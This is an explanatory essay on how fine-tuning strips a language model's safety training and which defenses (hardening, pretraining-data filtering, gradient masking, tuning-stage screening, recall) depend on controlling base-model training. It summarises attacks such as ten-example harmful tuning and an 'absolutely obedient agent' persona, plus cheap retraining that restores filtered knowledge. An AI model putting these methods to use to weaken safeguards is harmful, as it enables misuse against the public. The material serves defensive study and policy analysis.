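# Fine-tuning defenses that require control of base-model training

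## How fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a relatively small set of examples, usually to prepare it for one job, such as answering a shop's customers or sorting financial reports. Several companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can then use the tuned copy of the model. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which some customers cause on purpose and others cause without noticing.

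Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses. Any company that runs the fine-tuning can apply some of them. Others work only if the developer builds them in while making the model, which a company that tunes somebody else's model normally can't do. This seems to favor companies that train their own models and keep them private, but how much depends on whether the built-in defenses hold up, and they might not because of how fine-tuning works.

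### The life of a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After pretraining, the model has learned a great deal, including things its developer would not want it to explain to the public, and it does not reliably refuse requests.

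Safety training comes next. The developer trains the model on examples of refusals to harmful requests, or has people rate its answers and trains it toward the ones they prefer, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Papers usually call this stage alignment. Out of it comes the base model, meaning the model that a customer's job starts from, with any safety training already inside. (Many papers keep "base model" for the product of pretraining alone.)

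Then the customer's fine-tuning job runs, followed by deployment, when somebody puts the tuned copy on servers to answer real users. Who does this work depends on who holds the weights. A closed-model vendor, such as OpenAI, trains a model and keeps the weights private. An open-weight developer, such as Meta with its Llama models, publishes its weights for download. A host, such as Together AI, runs other people's published models on its own machines and tunes them for customers.

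| Stage | Closed model | Open-weight model on a third-party host |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Closed-model vendor | Open-weight developer |
| Safety training | Closed-model vendor | Open-weight developer |
| Fine-tuning job | Closed-model vendor, on the customer's data | Host, on the customer's data |
| Deployment | Closed-model vendor | Host, or the customer on its own machines |

The host becomes involved only when the fine-tuning job starts, after the base model is finished. The base model's developer may not know that the job is running.

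### What a fine-tuning job takes in and gives back

A hypothetical telephone company, which later sections also use as an example, wants a support chatbot and has exported 1,000 dialogues from its help desk. Nobody at the company has read them all. Staff did their jobs in 980 of them, but in the other 20 a careless employee helped a caller do something harmful, such as read an ex-partner's messages or pass a credit check under another name.

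The company would most likely order supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of such a job in a form equivalent to this:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the base model's weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that the job makes to them. Each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a wanted answer $a_i$. The job adjusts the weights in small steps, one after each batch of examples, to find the $\Delta\theta$ that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible. The formula has no term for refusing harmful requests, or for anything else the base model used to do. It also treats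 a dialogue about reading somebody else's messages the same way as one about a broken router.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores answers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Supervised tuning uses a different training signal but also changes the weights.

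A fine-tuning job can change all the weights, which is expensive for a large model, or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to $W$, giving $W + BA$. At a "rank" of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers on GPT-3, with quality equal to or better than full fine-tuning on the models it tested. Microsoft uses LoRA in its tuning service. In a worked example from *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), part of Stanford's research-computing guide RCpedia, a LoRA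 job costing under $5 raised a small open model's accuracy at sorting Reddit posts from 41 to 78 percent.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires the customer to provide a text file with one example per line and at least 10 lines, and recommends starting with 50 good examples. The job's settings are the number of epochs (passes through the file), the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. OpenAI keeps the weights and gives the customer the name of a hosted model, beginning with "ft:", to which the customer can send requests. OpenAI is closing this self-serve business and will take no new jobs from January 6, 2027.

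A host can also let customers download the model they fine-tuned. According to Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* page, customers can use the model through a private endpoint on Together's servers or download it, either as the adapter alone or as the adapter merged with the base model into one self-contained set of weights. Customers who download the model can run it anywhere, where the host can't see how it is used.

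### Ten examples and twenty cents

Refusal is a behavior that the model learned, and it depends on the same weights that produce the rest of the model's output. A fine-tuning job that changes those weights can therefore also change what the model refuses. Many services also use filters to catch bad requests and bad answers, but these are separate from the model.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning can undo safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's public service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of use that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

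The first experiments used explicitly harmful questions and answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of these examples for five epochs cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Llama's rate rose from 0.3 to 50.0 percent with ten examples and to 80.0 percent with 100. The ten-example job updated Llama's weights five times, whereas safety training had used thousands of examples or more. The screening that OpenAI applied to customers' files at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples.

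The tuned models also complied with kinds of requests that the examples didn't cover. In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the same team took this to mean that tuning removes guardrails and exposes behavior the model already had, rather than adding new behavior. That seems right to me for tuning on ten examples, which are far too few to teach a model how malware works.

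Their next set of ten examples contained nothing harmful. The examples gave the model a new identity, an "absolutely obedient agent", and trained it to begin its answers to innocent requests with a promise to obey. With the same persona prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was zero before tuning and 87.3 percent after ten epochs. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten examples.

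The last experiments used Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers that a customer might use in good faith. One epoch of Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. Llama's rate rose from below 1 percent to 16.1 percent with Alpaca and 12.1 percent with Dolly. The damage was smaller than in the attacks. It generally grew with higher learning rates and smaller batches, so a customer who chooses settings carelessly can weaken a model's safety further without meaning to.

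### Why refusals give way so easily

In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did their own safety training on a Llama 2 model, then tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples. These mixed a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative with a varying share of harmful questions and answers. As the harmful share rose, the model forgot more of its safety training, doing worse on the examples that had taught it to refuse. Training on harmful data also made harmful answers that the model had never seen more probable, which looks more like the revival of something learned in pretraining than forgetting. Freezing the original weights didn't prevent these effects, because the model that answers users adds the adapter to the frozen weights.

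Why the forgetting should be so quick is less settled. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* collects several candidate explanations.

One explanation, which that 2026 paper takes from earlier work, is that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that gets past "I can't help with that" responds as if it had never had the training. This would explain why the obedient-agent examples worked, since they trained those opening words. Another is that refusal depends on a sparse set of weights. A third, called "elasticity", is that pretraining used so much more data than safety training that any further tuning tends to pull the model back toward its pretrained state. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that benign tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests toward a refusal. More than one of these explanations could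 be true.

Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken safety training. When Huang and colleagues tuned a model on the film reviews alone, its harmful answers hardly increased, whereas tuning on Alpaca had clearly increased them in the 2023 tests. This may be because the film-review data trains a model to output a label, while Alpaca trains it to do whatever the user asks. But Huang and colleagues also chose a low learning rate, partly because it kept harm down, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the settings.

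Other work does suggest that the fine-tuning data can be responsible. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) pairs harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses with harmless answers, and examines when training on these pairs also makes the model comply with harmful requests. A business that wanted its overcautious chatbot to refuse less would write similar examples.

Fine-tuning can still undo safety training in models newer than those of 2023. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on purely benign examples can still compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions, though the strength of attacks varied considerably between models and did not change steadily with size. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, broke the refusals of all 21 open-weight models they tampered with.

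### Deliberate and accidental harm

Harmful fine-tuning is any further training that weakens a model's safety behavior, whether or not the customer intended it. It can be deliberate, as when a customer wants a model that will help with fraud or malware. Huang and colleagues add that a customer might do it to get the service provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers would come from the provider's own servers. They consider accidents more common. A company running the job may find it hard to tell deliberate harm from an accident, because a malicious customer and a careless one can upload the same file.

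Huang and colleagues describe such a file by its harmful share, $p$. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo had $p = 1$, the Alpaca job had $p = 0$, and the telephone company's file has $p = 0.02$. That file contains 20 harmful dialogues, twice as many as Qi and colleagues needed. Counting repeats, the job would process 60 harmful dialogues over three epochs, compared with 50 harmful examples in the 2023 attack. But the file also contains 980 ordinary dialogues, and harm rises with the harmful share, so the damage should be smaller than in a pure attack. How much smaller depends on the base model and the settings.

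The company could easily miss this. In Huang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the customer's own task barely changed as the harmful share rose. Staff who test the new chatbot on billing questions will probably be pleased with it, and they won't learn that it has stopped refusing requests it should refuse unless they make one. Finding and deleting the 20 bad dialogues would help, but the other 980 would still train the model to give callers what they ask for, and the Alpaca result is a reason not to assume that those are safe on their own.

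## Which defenses need control of training, and who has it

Several measures could help the telephone company's chatbot keep refusing dangerous requests, and researchers usually sort them by when they act. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, uses three stages. Alignment-stage defenses, or hardening, change the safety training so that the base model holds up better under later tuning, for instance by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning steps and training the model to withstand them. Tuning-stage defenses act while the customer's fine-tuning job runs, by mixing in examples of refusals or adding a safety term to the training objective. Post-tuning defenses repair the finished copy with a short round of new safety training or with edits to particular weights.

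Other surveys divide the stages slightly differently. Huang and colleagues add an earlier stage, pretraining, in which the developer removes harmful text from the corpus. Li and colleagues divide defenses into pre-tuning, during-tuning and post-tuning phases and mostly leave out pretraining.

You can't tell from these schemes who can deploy a given defense. Li and colleagues' pre-tuning phase includes both Vaccine and BackdoorAlign. Vaccine changes the safety training so that the model learns to keep refusing even when its internal representations are disturbed. With BackdoorAlign, the company running the fine-tuning job adds a few safety examples to the customer's file, each marked with a secret string of 150 random tokens, and later puts the same string in front of every user's message to trigger safe behavior. Together AI could use BackdoorAlign on a Llama model without Meta's help, provided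 that it also served the tuned model, but to use Vaccine it would have to redo Meta's safety training.

Much of the research assumes that one company controls every stage. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the service provider has full control over safety training, tuning and deployment. They also assume that it keeps two datasets for designing defenses, one that pairs harmful questions with safe answers and one that pairs them with harmful answers. These assumptions fit the case where OpenAI tunes its own models, but not the case where Together AI tunes Meta's.

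Li and colleagues come closer to an answer by grouping defenders according to their access to the model. Some defenses need all of the model's weights, while others need only the adapter, the probabilities of output tokens, or the text. A host that has downloaded a Llama model has the highest level of access because it can read every weight, but it had no say in how Meta trained the model.

### Four separate powers

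Training control is the power to choose the data and objectives used to train the base model, from pretraining through the last round of safety training. A company that takes finished weights and trains them further before customers fine-tune them has partial control, because it chooses the data and objectives only for that last step.

Access to the private safety-training data (the actual prompts, refusals and human ratings) is a separate form of control. Whoever has this data can check which refusals a fine-tuned model has forgotten and mix the original examples back into a customer's fine-tuning job. Huang and colleagues did their own safety training on Llama 2 with BeaverTails, a public dataset, because they couldn't otherwise have tracked how much of that training the model forgot.

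A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't necessarily publish its safety-training data. Hossain and colleagues describe the details of the safety training behind the Mistral and Qwen models as unknown, although anyone can download those models. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) write in *SafeTuneBed* that platforms fully control the safety-training data and can keep an internal set of harmful prompts for designing defenses. A host without the original data can write its own harmful prompts, but it needs a substitute for that data, such as BeaverTails. Amazon's commercial service Nova Forge can blend Amazon's own training data into a customer's training run.

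Job control is the power to decide what goes into a particular customer's training file, which algorithm and settings the tuning job uses, whether the job runs at all, and whether the customer gets the result. Companies often leave part of this control to customers. Huang and colleagues assume that the customer has no say over the settings, but OpenAI's service lets the customer choose several of them. Tinker, a tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines, goes further and lets customers write their own training objectives. A company that allows this can't rely on a safety term in the objective.

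Recall is the power to withdraw or replace a set of weights, and any tuned copies, everywhere they run. Publishing the weights ends this power permanently, because other people will still have the file even if a host removes the model from its own machines. Thinking Machines, which publishes its models, acknowledges in its release policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, that release is irreversible.

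OpenAI can still withdraw the models it keeps private. In a notice to fine-tuning customers, which a user quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI promises to keep each tuned model running until it retires the base model. Replacing a model is harder than withdrawing it. A tuned copy consists of the old weights plus the changes from the fine-tuning job, so repairing the base model doesn't fix the copy until someone runs the job again, which customers of OpenAI's self-serve platform won't be able to do after January 6, 2027.

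In the table, each company plays one role only, so the open-weight developer doesn't also sell tuning.

| Defense | Power it needs | Closed-model vendor | Open-weight developer | Host of open weights | Cloud company hosting another firm's closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Training control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hardening | Training control, at least of the last step | Yes | Yes | Only by retraining the published weights first | Only if its contract lets it retrain the model |
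| Mixing the original safety data into a job | Private safety data and job control | Yes | No, but it can publish the data | No, but it can use substitutes | Only if the vendor shares the data |
| Screening files, adding other safety examples, limiting how far weights move | Job control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing or repairing the tuned copy | Job control | Yes | No | Yes, before any download | Yes |
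| Withdrawing or replacing a flawed model everywhere | Recall | Yes, with the help of any cloud partner | No | No, only on its own machines | No, only on its own machines |

Closed vendors and open-weight developers have the same entries wherever a defense needs only training control. They differ over running jobs and over recall.

### Companies that fit more than one column

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. It hosts these models in its own environment, where they don't interact with OpenAI's services, and doesn't make customers' training data available to OpenAI. It also tests tuned models for harmful answers and logs only whether each one is deployable. If the telephone company tuned a model there, Microsoft would hold the 1,000 dialogues, but OpenAI, which trained the model to refuse, would never see them. OpenAI could still harden a model before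 handing it over. But it couldn't remove the model from Azure just by turning off its own servers, so recalling the model would depend partly on Microsoft.

Microsoft has more rights to OpenAI's models than an ordinary cloud company would. As OpenAI described their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence. Research here excludes model weights and fine-tuning code, and Microsoft keeps its rights to those. The agreement therefore treats having a model and knowing how to make one as separate assets, and neither gives Microsoft a say in how OpenAI trains its next model.

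Thinking Machines' control over fine-tuning depends on the model. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), the company trained its Inkling model from scratch, then published the weights and opened the model to fine-tuning on Tinker in July 2026. It therefore has every power except recall over Inkling jobs on Tinker, though it shares job control with its customers. Tinker also offers other developers' models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which were added in a December 2025 announcement, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. For those models, Thinking Machines has the same powers as any other host.

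Inkling 2 Small began as a closed model. Thinking Machines offered it on Tinker on November 5 but withheld the weights, planning to publish them a week later, after outside safety testing (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Customers could tune the model at once but could download their tuned copies only after the release.

Having training control over a model is separate from keeping its weights secret. The company behind Inkling 2 Small trained the model before publishing it, so any hardening would still be in the published file. By publishing, the company lost the ability to recall the model, and it has no job control over anyone who tunes it elsewhere. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure and keeps their weights secret, but it didn't choose how to train them.

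When a customer fine-tunes a model on its own computers, other parties can do very little to protect it. Suppose the telephone company downloads Inkling and runs the job itself. It now has job control and could screen its dialogues or add safety examples from a public dataset. It probably won't, because nobody there suspects a problem, and a customer who wants help with fraud certainly won't. In both cases, the model has only the protection that the developer put into the weights.

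### What a host controls

Hossain and colleagues write that tuning-stage and post-tuning defenses "presuppose centralized control over fine-tuning", which makes them mainly useful to commercial services. They add that open-weight models spread and change without oversight, so hardening is the only kind of defense that stays with the model. This is true of a published file taken as a whole, which is the case TamperBench covers, where the attacker has the weights and can do anything to them.

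But a company that hosts open-weight models is a commercial service too. When the telephone company uploads its file to Together AI, the job runs on Together's machines. Together can screen the dialogues, add refusals, limit how far the weights move, test the result or turn the job down, even though anyone can download the same Llama model. A host therefore has the central control that Hossain and colleagues have in mind over the jobs it runs. Control depends on who runs the job, and public weights only make it easier for the customer to choose somebody else.

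A host can also decide how long it keeps control of a tuned model. Together gives up control when it lets a customer download the tuned copy. Microsoft doesn't allow downloads of models that customers tune through its serverless cloud service, so it can still withdraw them.

Customers' ability to leave matters more for some customers than for others. A fraudster whom Together turns away can download Llama and tune it at home. The telephone company has no reason to leave, since it doesn't know that its file contains anything harmful. If accidents are more common than deliberate misuse, as Huang and colleagues believe, a host may be able to apply its defenses to most of the harmful jobs that customers bring to it, though perhaps not to the most dangerous ones.

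### The argument for closed vendors

The case that closed vendors can protect fine-tuning better than hosts goes like this:

1. Some defenses work only if a developer builds them in while training the base model.
2. A host that tunes somebody else's weights cannot build them in.
3. These defenses add real protection beyond what a host can achieve with its own measures.
4. A closed vendor can also repair or withdraw a model after someone finds a weakness, and nobody can do that for every copy of a published model.
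5. Therefore closed vendors can protect fine-tuning better than hosts can.

Filtering pretraining data clearly fits the first two premises, because a host receives the model after it has been trained on the corpus. Hardening fits less well. TamperBench includes five hardened variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which researchers made from Meta's published model. A host with enough engineers and computing power could do the same before giving customers access to a model. Microsoft retrained DeepSeek's R1 model, so a cloud company could plausibly take on this kind of work.

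A host could harden a model itself but normally wouldn't, for practical reasons. It would have to repeat the work for every new model, check that the model was still good at everything else, and explain to customers why its Llama differs from Meta's. The original would also stay available for download, so the hardening would protect only the host's own service. If the developer hardens the model before its first release, the defense applies to every later user, at least until somebody finds a way around it.

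A host can also benefit from a defense it couldn't have built. If Meta hardened its next Llama model, Together AI would receive the hardening with the weights and could add its own screening. The first three premises therefore favor whoever trains the model, whether or not that company releases the weights. They favor closed vendors only if open-weight developers don't harden their models or do it less well. Only the premise about repair and withdrawal depends on keeping the weights private.

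Experiments so far give mixed results on whether built-in defenses add real protection. Hossain and colleagues found that current hardening methods largely fail when attackers can try many settings. Li and colleagues found that a defense from one phase rarely works against attacks from another. That is a reason to combine defenses from several phases, which a closed vendor is well placed to do.

Li and colleagues note that hardening also has a cost advantage, since the developer pays for it once, during safety training, instead of adding work to every customer's job. This matters because, according to Huang and colleagues, repeating the safety training after every job would be too expensive. The fairest test would compare a host's full set of measures on an ordinary base model with the same measures on a hardened one, because a comparison with an unprotected model can't show whether hardening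 adds anything to what a host can already do.

The conclusion also concerns only what vendors can do. A closed vendor might have all four powers but use few of them, while a careful host makes good use of its one.

### Why Stanford put closed and open models close together

Stanford HAI took a much less favorable view of closed models in its January 2024 policy brief, arguing that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is "much closer" to an open model in risk than debates about regulation had assumed. Its main evidence was the ten-example test on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, from which it concluded that the closed model's safety training was as easy and cheap to get around as the open model's. No available mitigation was guaranteed to prevent this on either kind of model. Stanford HAI therefore advised policymakers to focus less on whether models are open or closed and more on how people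 use them, on sharing information and on reducing risk.

That result complicates the argument above. OpenAI had all four powers over GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but a customer could still remove most of its refusals for 20 cents, so having the powers was not enough. But the test measured the service as it was then, with screening that missed every harmful example, so it can't show how well a vendor could do by using its powers fully. The brief called on developers to invest more in prevention. The test also ended once the tuned model had answered the harmful questions, before OpenAI might have noticed the customer and shut the model down.

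Thinking Machines gives more weight to what a company can do afterward. It ranks hosted fine-tuning of withheld weights as riskier than ordinary access to a model, because tuning raises the worst misuse a customer could achieve, but less risky than publishing the weights, because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has an interest in this view, although it also publishes weights and isn't arguing for keeping models closed. The two positions are compatible, since hosted fine-tuning can bring a model's risk much closer to that of an open model and still leave it somewhat lower.

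A company that hosts open-weight models can also monitor its customers and revoke their access, as long as it doesn't let them download their tuned copies. But a customer whom Together AI cuts off can download the same Llama weights and run the fine-tuning job again elsewhere, while a customer whom OpenAI cuts off loses access to the model.

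## Removing dangerous material from pretraining data

The ten-example fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo drew out information the model had already learned. A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information by deleting text on a subject, such as growing pathogens, from the pretraining corpus. The same attack might then produce a model that complies with requests about that subject but lacks the information to answer them.

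A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may try anyway and get it wrong, whereas a model that refuses withholds an answer it has. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of small models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. One of the models then explained that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Developers can combine filtering with refusal training. With the same refusal training, models from the best version of the filter refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model.

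### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed public test of this approach. The researchers aimed to train models with little knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions relate to weapons but are harmless in themselves.

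Their filter has two stages. For the first, a Llama model read 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents. It estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter deletes the document if that estimate exceeds about 1 percent. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train one model, because matching words takes little computation and the classifier reads only a small part of the corpus.

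The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion contained much more science and instruction-following text than the rest. The team trained one model on the unfiltered data. For a "strong filter" model, it skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the blocklist flagged, more than 8 percent of the corpus. A "weak filter" model differed from the strong filter model only in the last 50 billion tokens, where the team kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless.

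Before scoring the models, the team dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43 percent of the remaining questions right and the two filtered models got 34 to 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In a harder format that hides the competing answers, the unfiltered model scored 36 percent and the strong-filter model scored no better than chance. Average scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning were 56.1 percent without filtering, 55.5 with the strong filter and 57.9 with the weak one, so filtering did not clearly lower performance on those tests.

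The unfiltered model was not very good at this biology. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets 65 percent on the same questions, and the experiment can't show how much filtering would lower the score of a model that strong.

### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the unwanted papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as unfiltered models protected by the best available post-training methods, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. The telephone company's 1,000 dialogues contain no virology. If they average 500 tokens each, three epochs come to 1.5 million tokens, about half a percent of the 305 million used in the experiment.

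In a test more relevant to a customer like that, the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as someone with no bad intentions might. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. The comparison method, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working. It trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. A careless customer can accidentally undo a model's training to refuse, but can't accidentally teach it a subject that isn't in the fine-tuning data.

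A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A chatbot with web search could therefore look up much of what its developer removed, though so could the person using it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstract this way, but every defense they tested failed when they combined fine-tuning with a prompt that supplied the relevant information.

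### Subjects and tendencies

Deleting virology from the corpus would not protect against the telephone company's 20 bad dialogues. It is hard to see what a developer could delete instead, because helping a caller read an ex-partner's messages takes little expertise and mostly requires a model that complies.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. They tested this on another team's two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which was pretrained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and prompts containing examples of compliance more easily elicited harmful responses from it.

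*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the wider literature with the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*. It similarly concludes that filtering can give durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simple tendencies or a niche topic within a science. Pretraining filters therefore protect against a narrow set of severe harms. They do little for the more common problem in hosted fine-tuning, where a tuned copy stops refusing requests that take no special knowledge to fulfill.

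The main evidence against filtering even for biology comes from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a private OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the filtering had brought no "easy wins".

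Casper and colleagues count this as a failure and suggest that the details of a filter matter a great deal. The halving seems the most likely cause. A model trained on half of the available virology papers still sees a lot of virology, and many of the facts in the removed papers will also appear in those that remain. By contrast, the Deep Ignorance blocklist caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in the team's own tests. The gpt-oss result is good evidence that diluting a subject doesn't work, but much weaker evidence about whether removing it would.

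### Filtering mistakes and dual-use subjects

The blocklist caught nearly everything in those tests, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were about the unwanted topics, so a developer who deletes everything it flags loses a good deal of harmless science. A filter that is too lenient leaves the dangerous knowledge in. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover either mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

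Rathi and Radford deleted individual tokens, such as those in a sentence about a drug inside an article about something else. Their models lost less knowledge of general biology than when they deleted whole documents, for the same reduction in medical ability. The effect grew with model size. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

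Other researchers let the model read the dangerous text but control where in the network the learning happens. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed it into a method called selective gradient masking. It works like this:

1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other internal units.
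2. When the model trains on text labeled dangerous, only the reserved weights change.
3. On some of the text labeled safe, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. All remaining text trains the whole network in the usual way.
5. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates labeling mistakes because the reserved weights begin to specialize. Unlabeled dangerous text then mostly changes those weights too, so removing them also removes most of what the model learned from that text. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, at most about 2 percent of the information in unlabeled Spanish text leaked into the rest of the network, even when 40 percent of the Spanish had no label.

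Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, it retained less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after a strict filter that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Restoring it after RMU, a standard method for removing a subject from a finished model, took 13 million tokens. The team's method required about 5 or 6 percent more computation. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the team did not test real weapons knowledge.

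Hacking is a harder case than virology, because the text that teaches someone to find and fix a security flaw also teaches how to exploit one. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit a skill so closely tied to a useful one. Developers can partly address this by confining the subject to removable weights, so that one training run produces both a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for filtered models, which could search a restricted database for trusted users. Either way, the public gets a model that is worse at defense as well as attack. Closed vendors have an advantage because they can choose which customers get the full version and change that decision later. An open-weight developer can publish the reduced model and offer the full one privately, but an ordinary host will receive only the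 reduced one.

### What a host can do, and what it inherits

To filter the corpus behind a finished model, a host would need that corpus and would have to repeat the pretraining. Pretraining one Deep Ignorance model took about five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and commercial models are usually far larger and train on far more text. The host could instead apply an unlearning method like RMU to the finished model, but further training undoes these methods much sooner than it undoes filtering.

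*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. The method adds new experts, trains the model so that dangerous knowledge moves into them, and then removes them. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 scored 83 percent on WMDP-Bio before this process and 32 percent after it. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, its score rose to 43 percent, while the score of the model treated with the best competing method rose from 44 to 78 percent.

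A host with enough computing power could do this to a published model. The host would then have partial control of training, as it does when it hardens a model itself. But in the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the new experts stay attached during the later training and are removed at delivery. This suits a company that runs the tuning job, but it provides less evidence about what happens when someone downloads the reduced model and trains it on material about weapons.

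Hosts inherit filtering from the model's developer, as they would hardening. The resulting gap in the model's knowledge carries over into every fine-tuned copy, including those that customers download. EleutherAI has published the Deep Ignorance models, so a host such as Together AI could serve one with the protection its developers built in.

The host inherits the developer's choices about what to remove, and a developer with full control of training may remove little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new model's corpus, and describes filters for individual harms as a step for future training.

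### Putting the knowledge back

A determined attacker can teach a filtered model what was removed from its training data, and the computing costs very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the long fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of text. Restoring the lost abilities in their largest model cost at most about $80 in computing.

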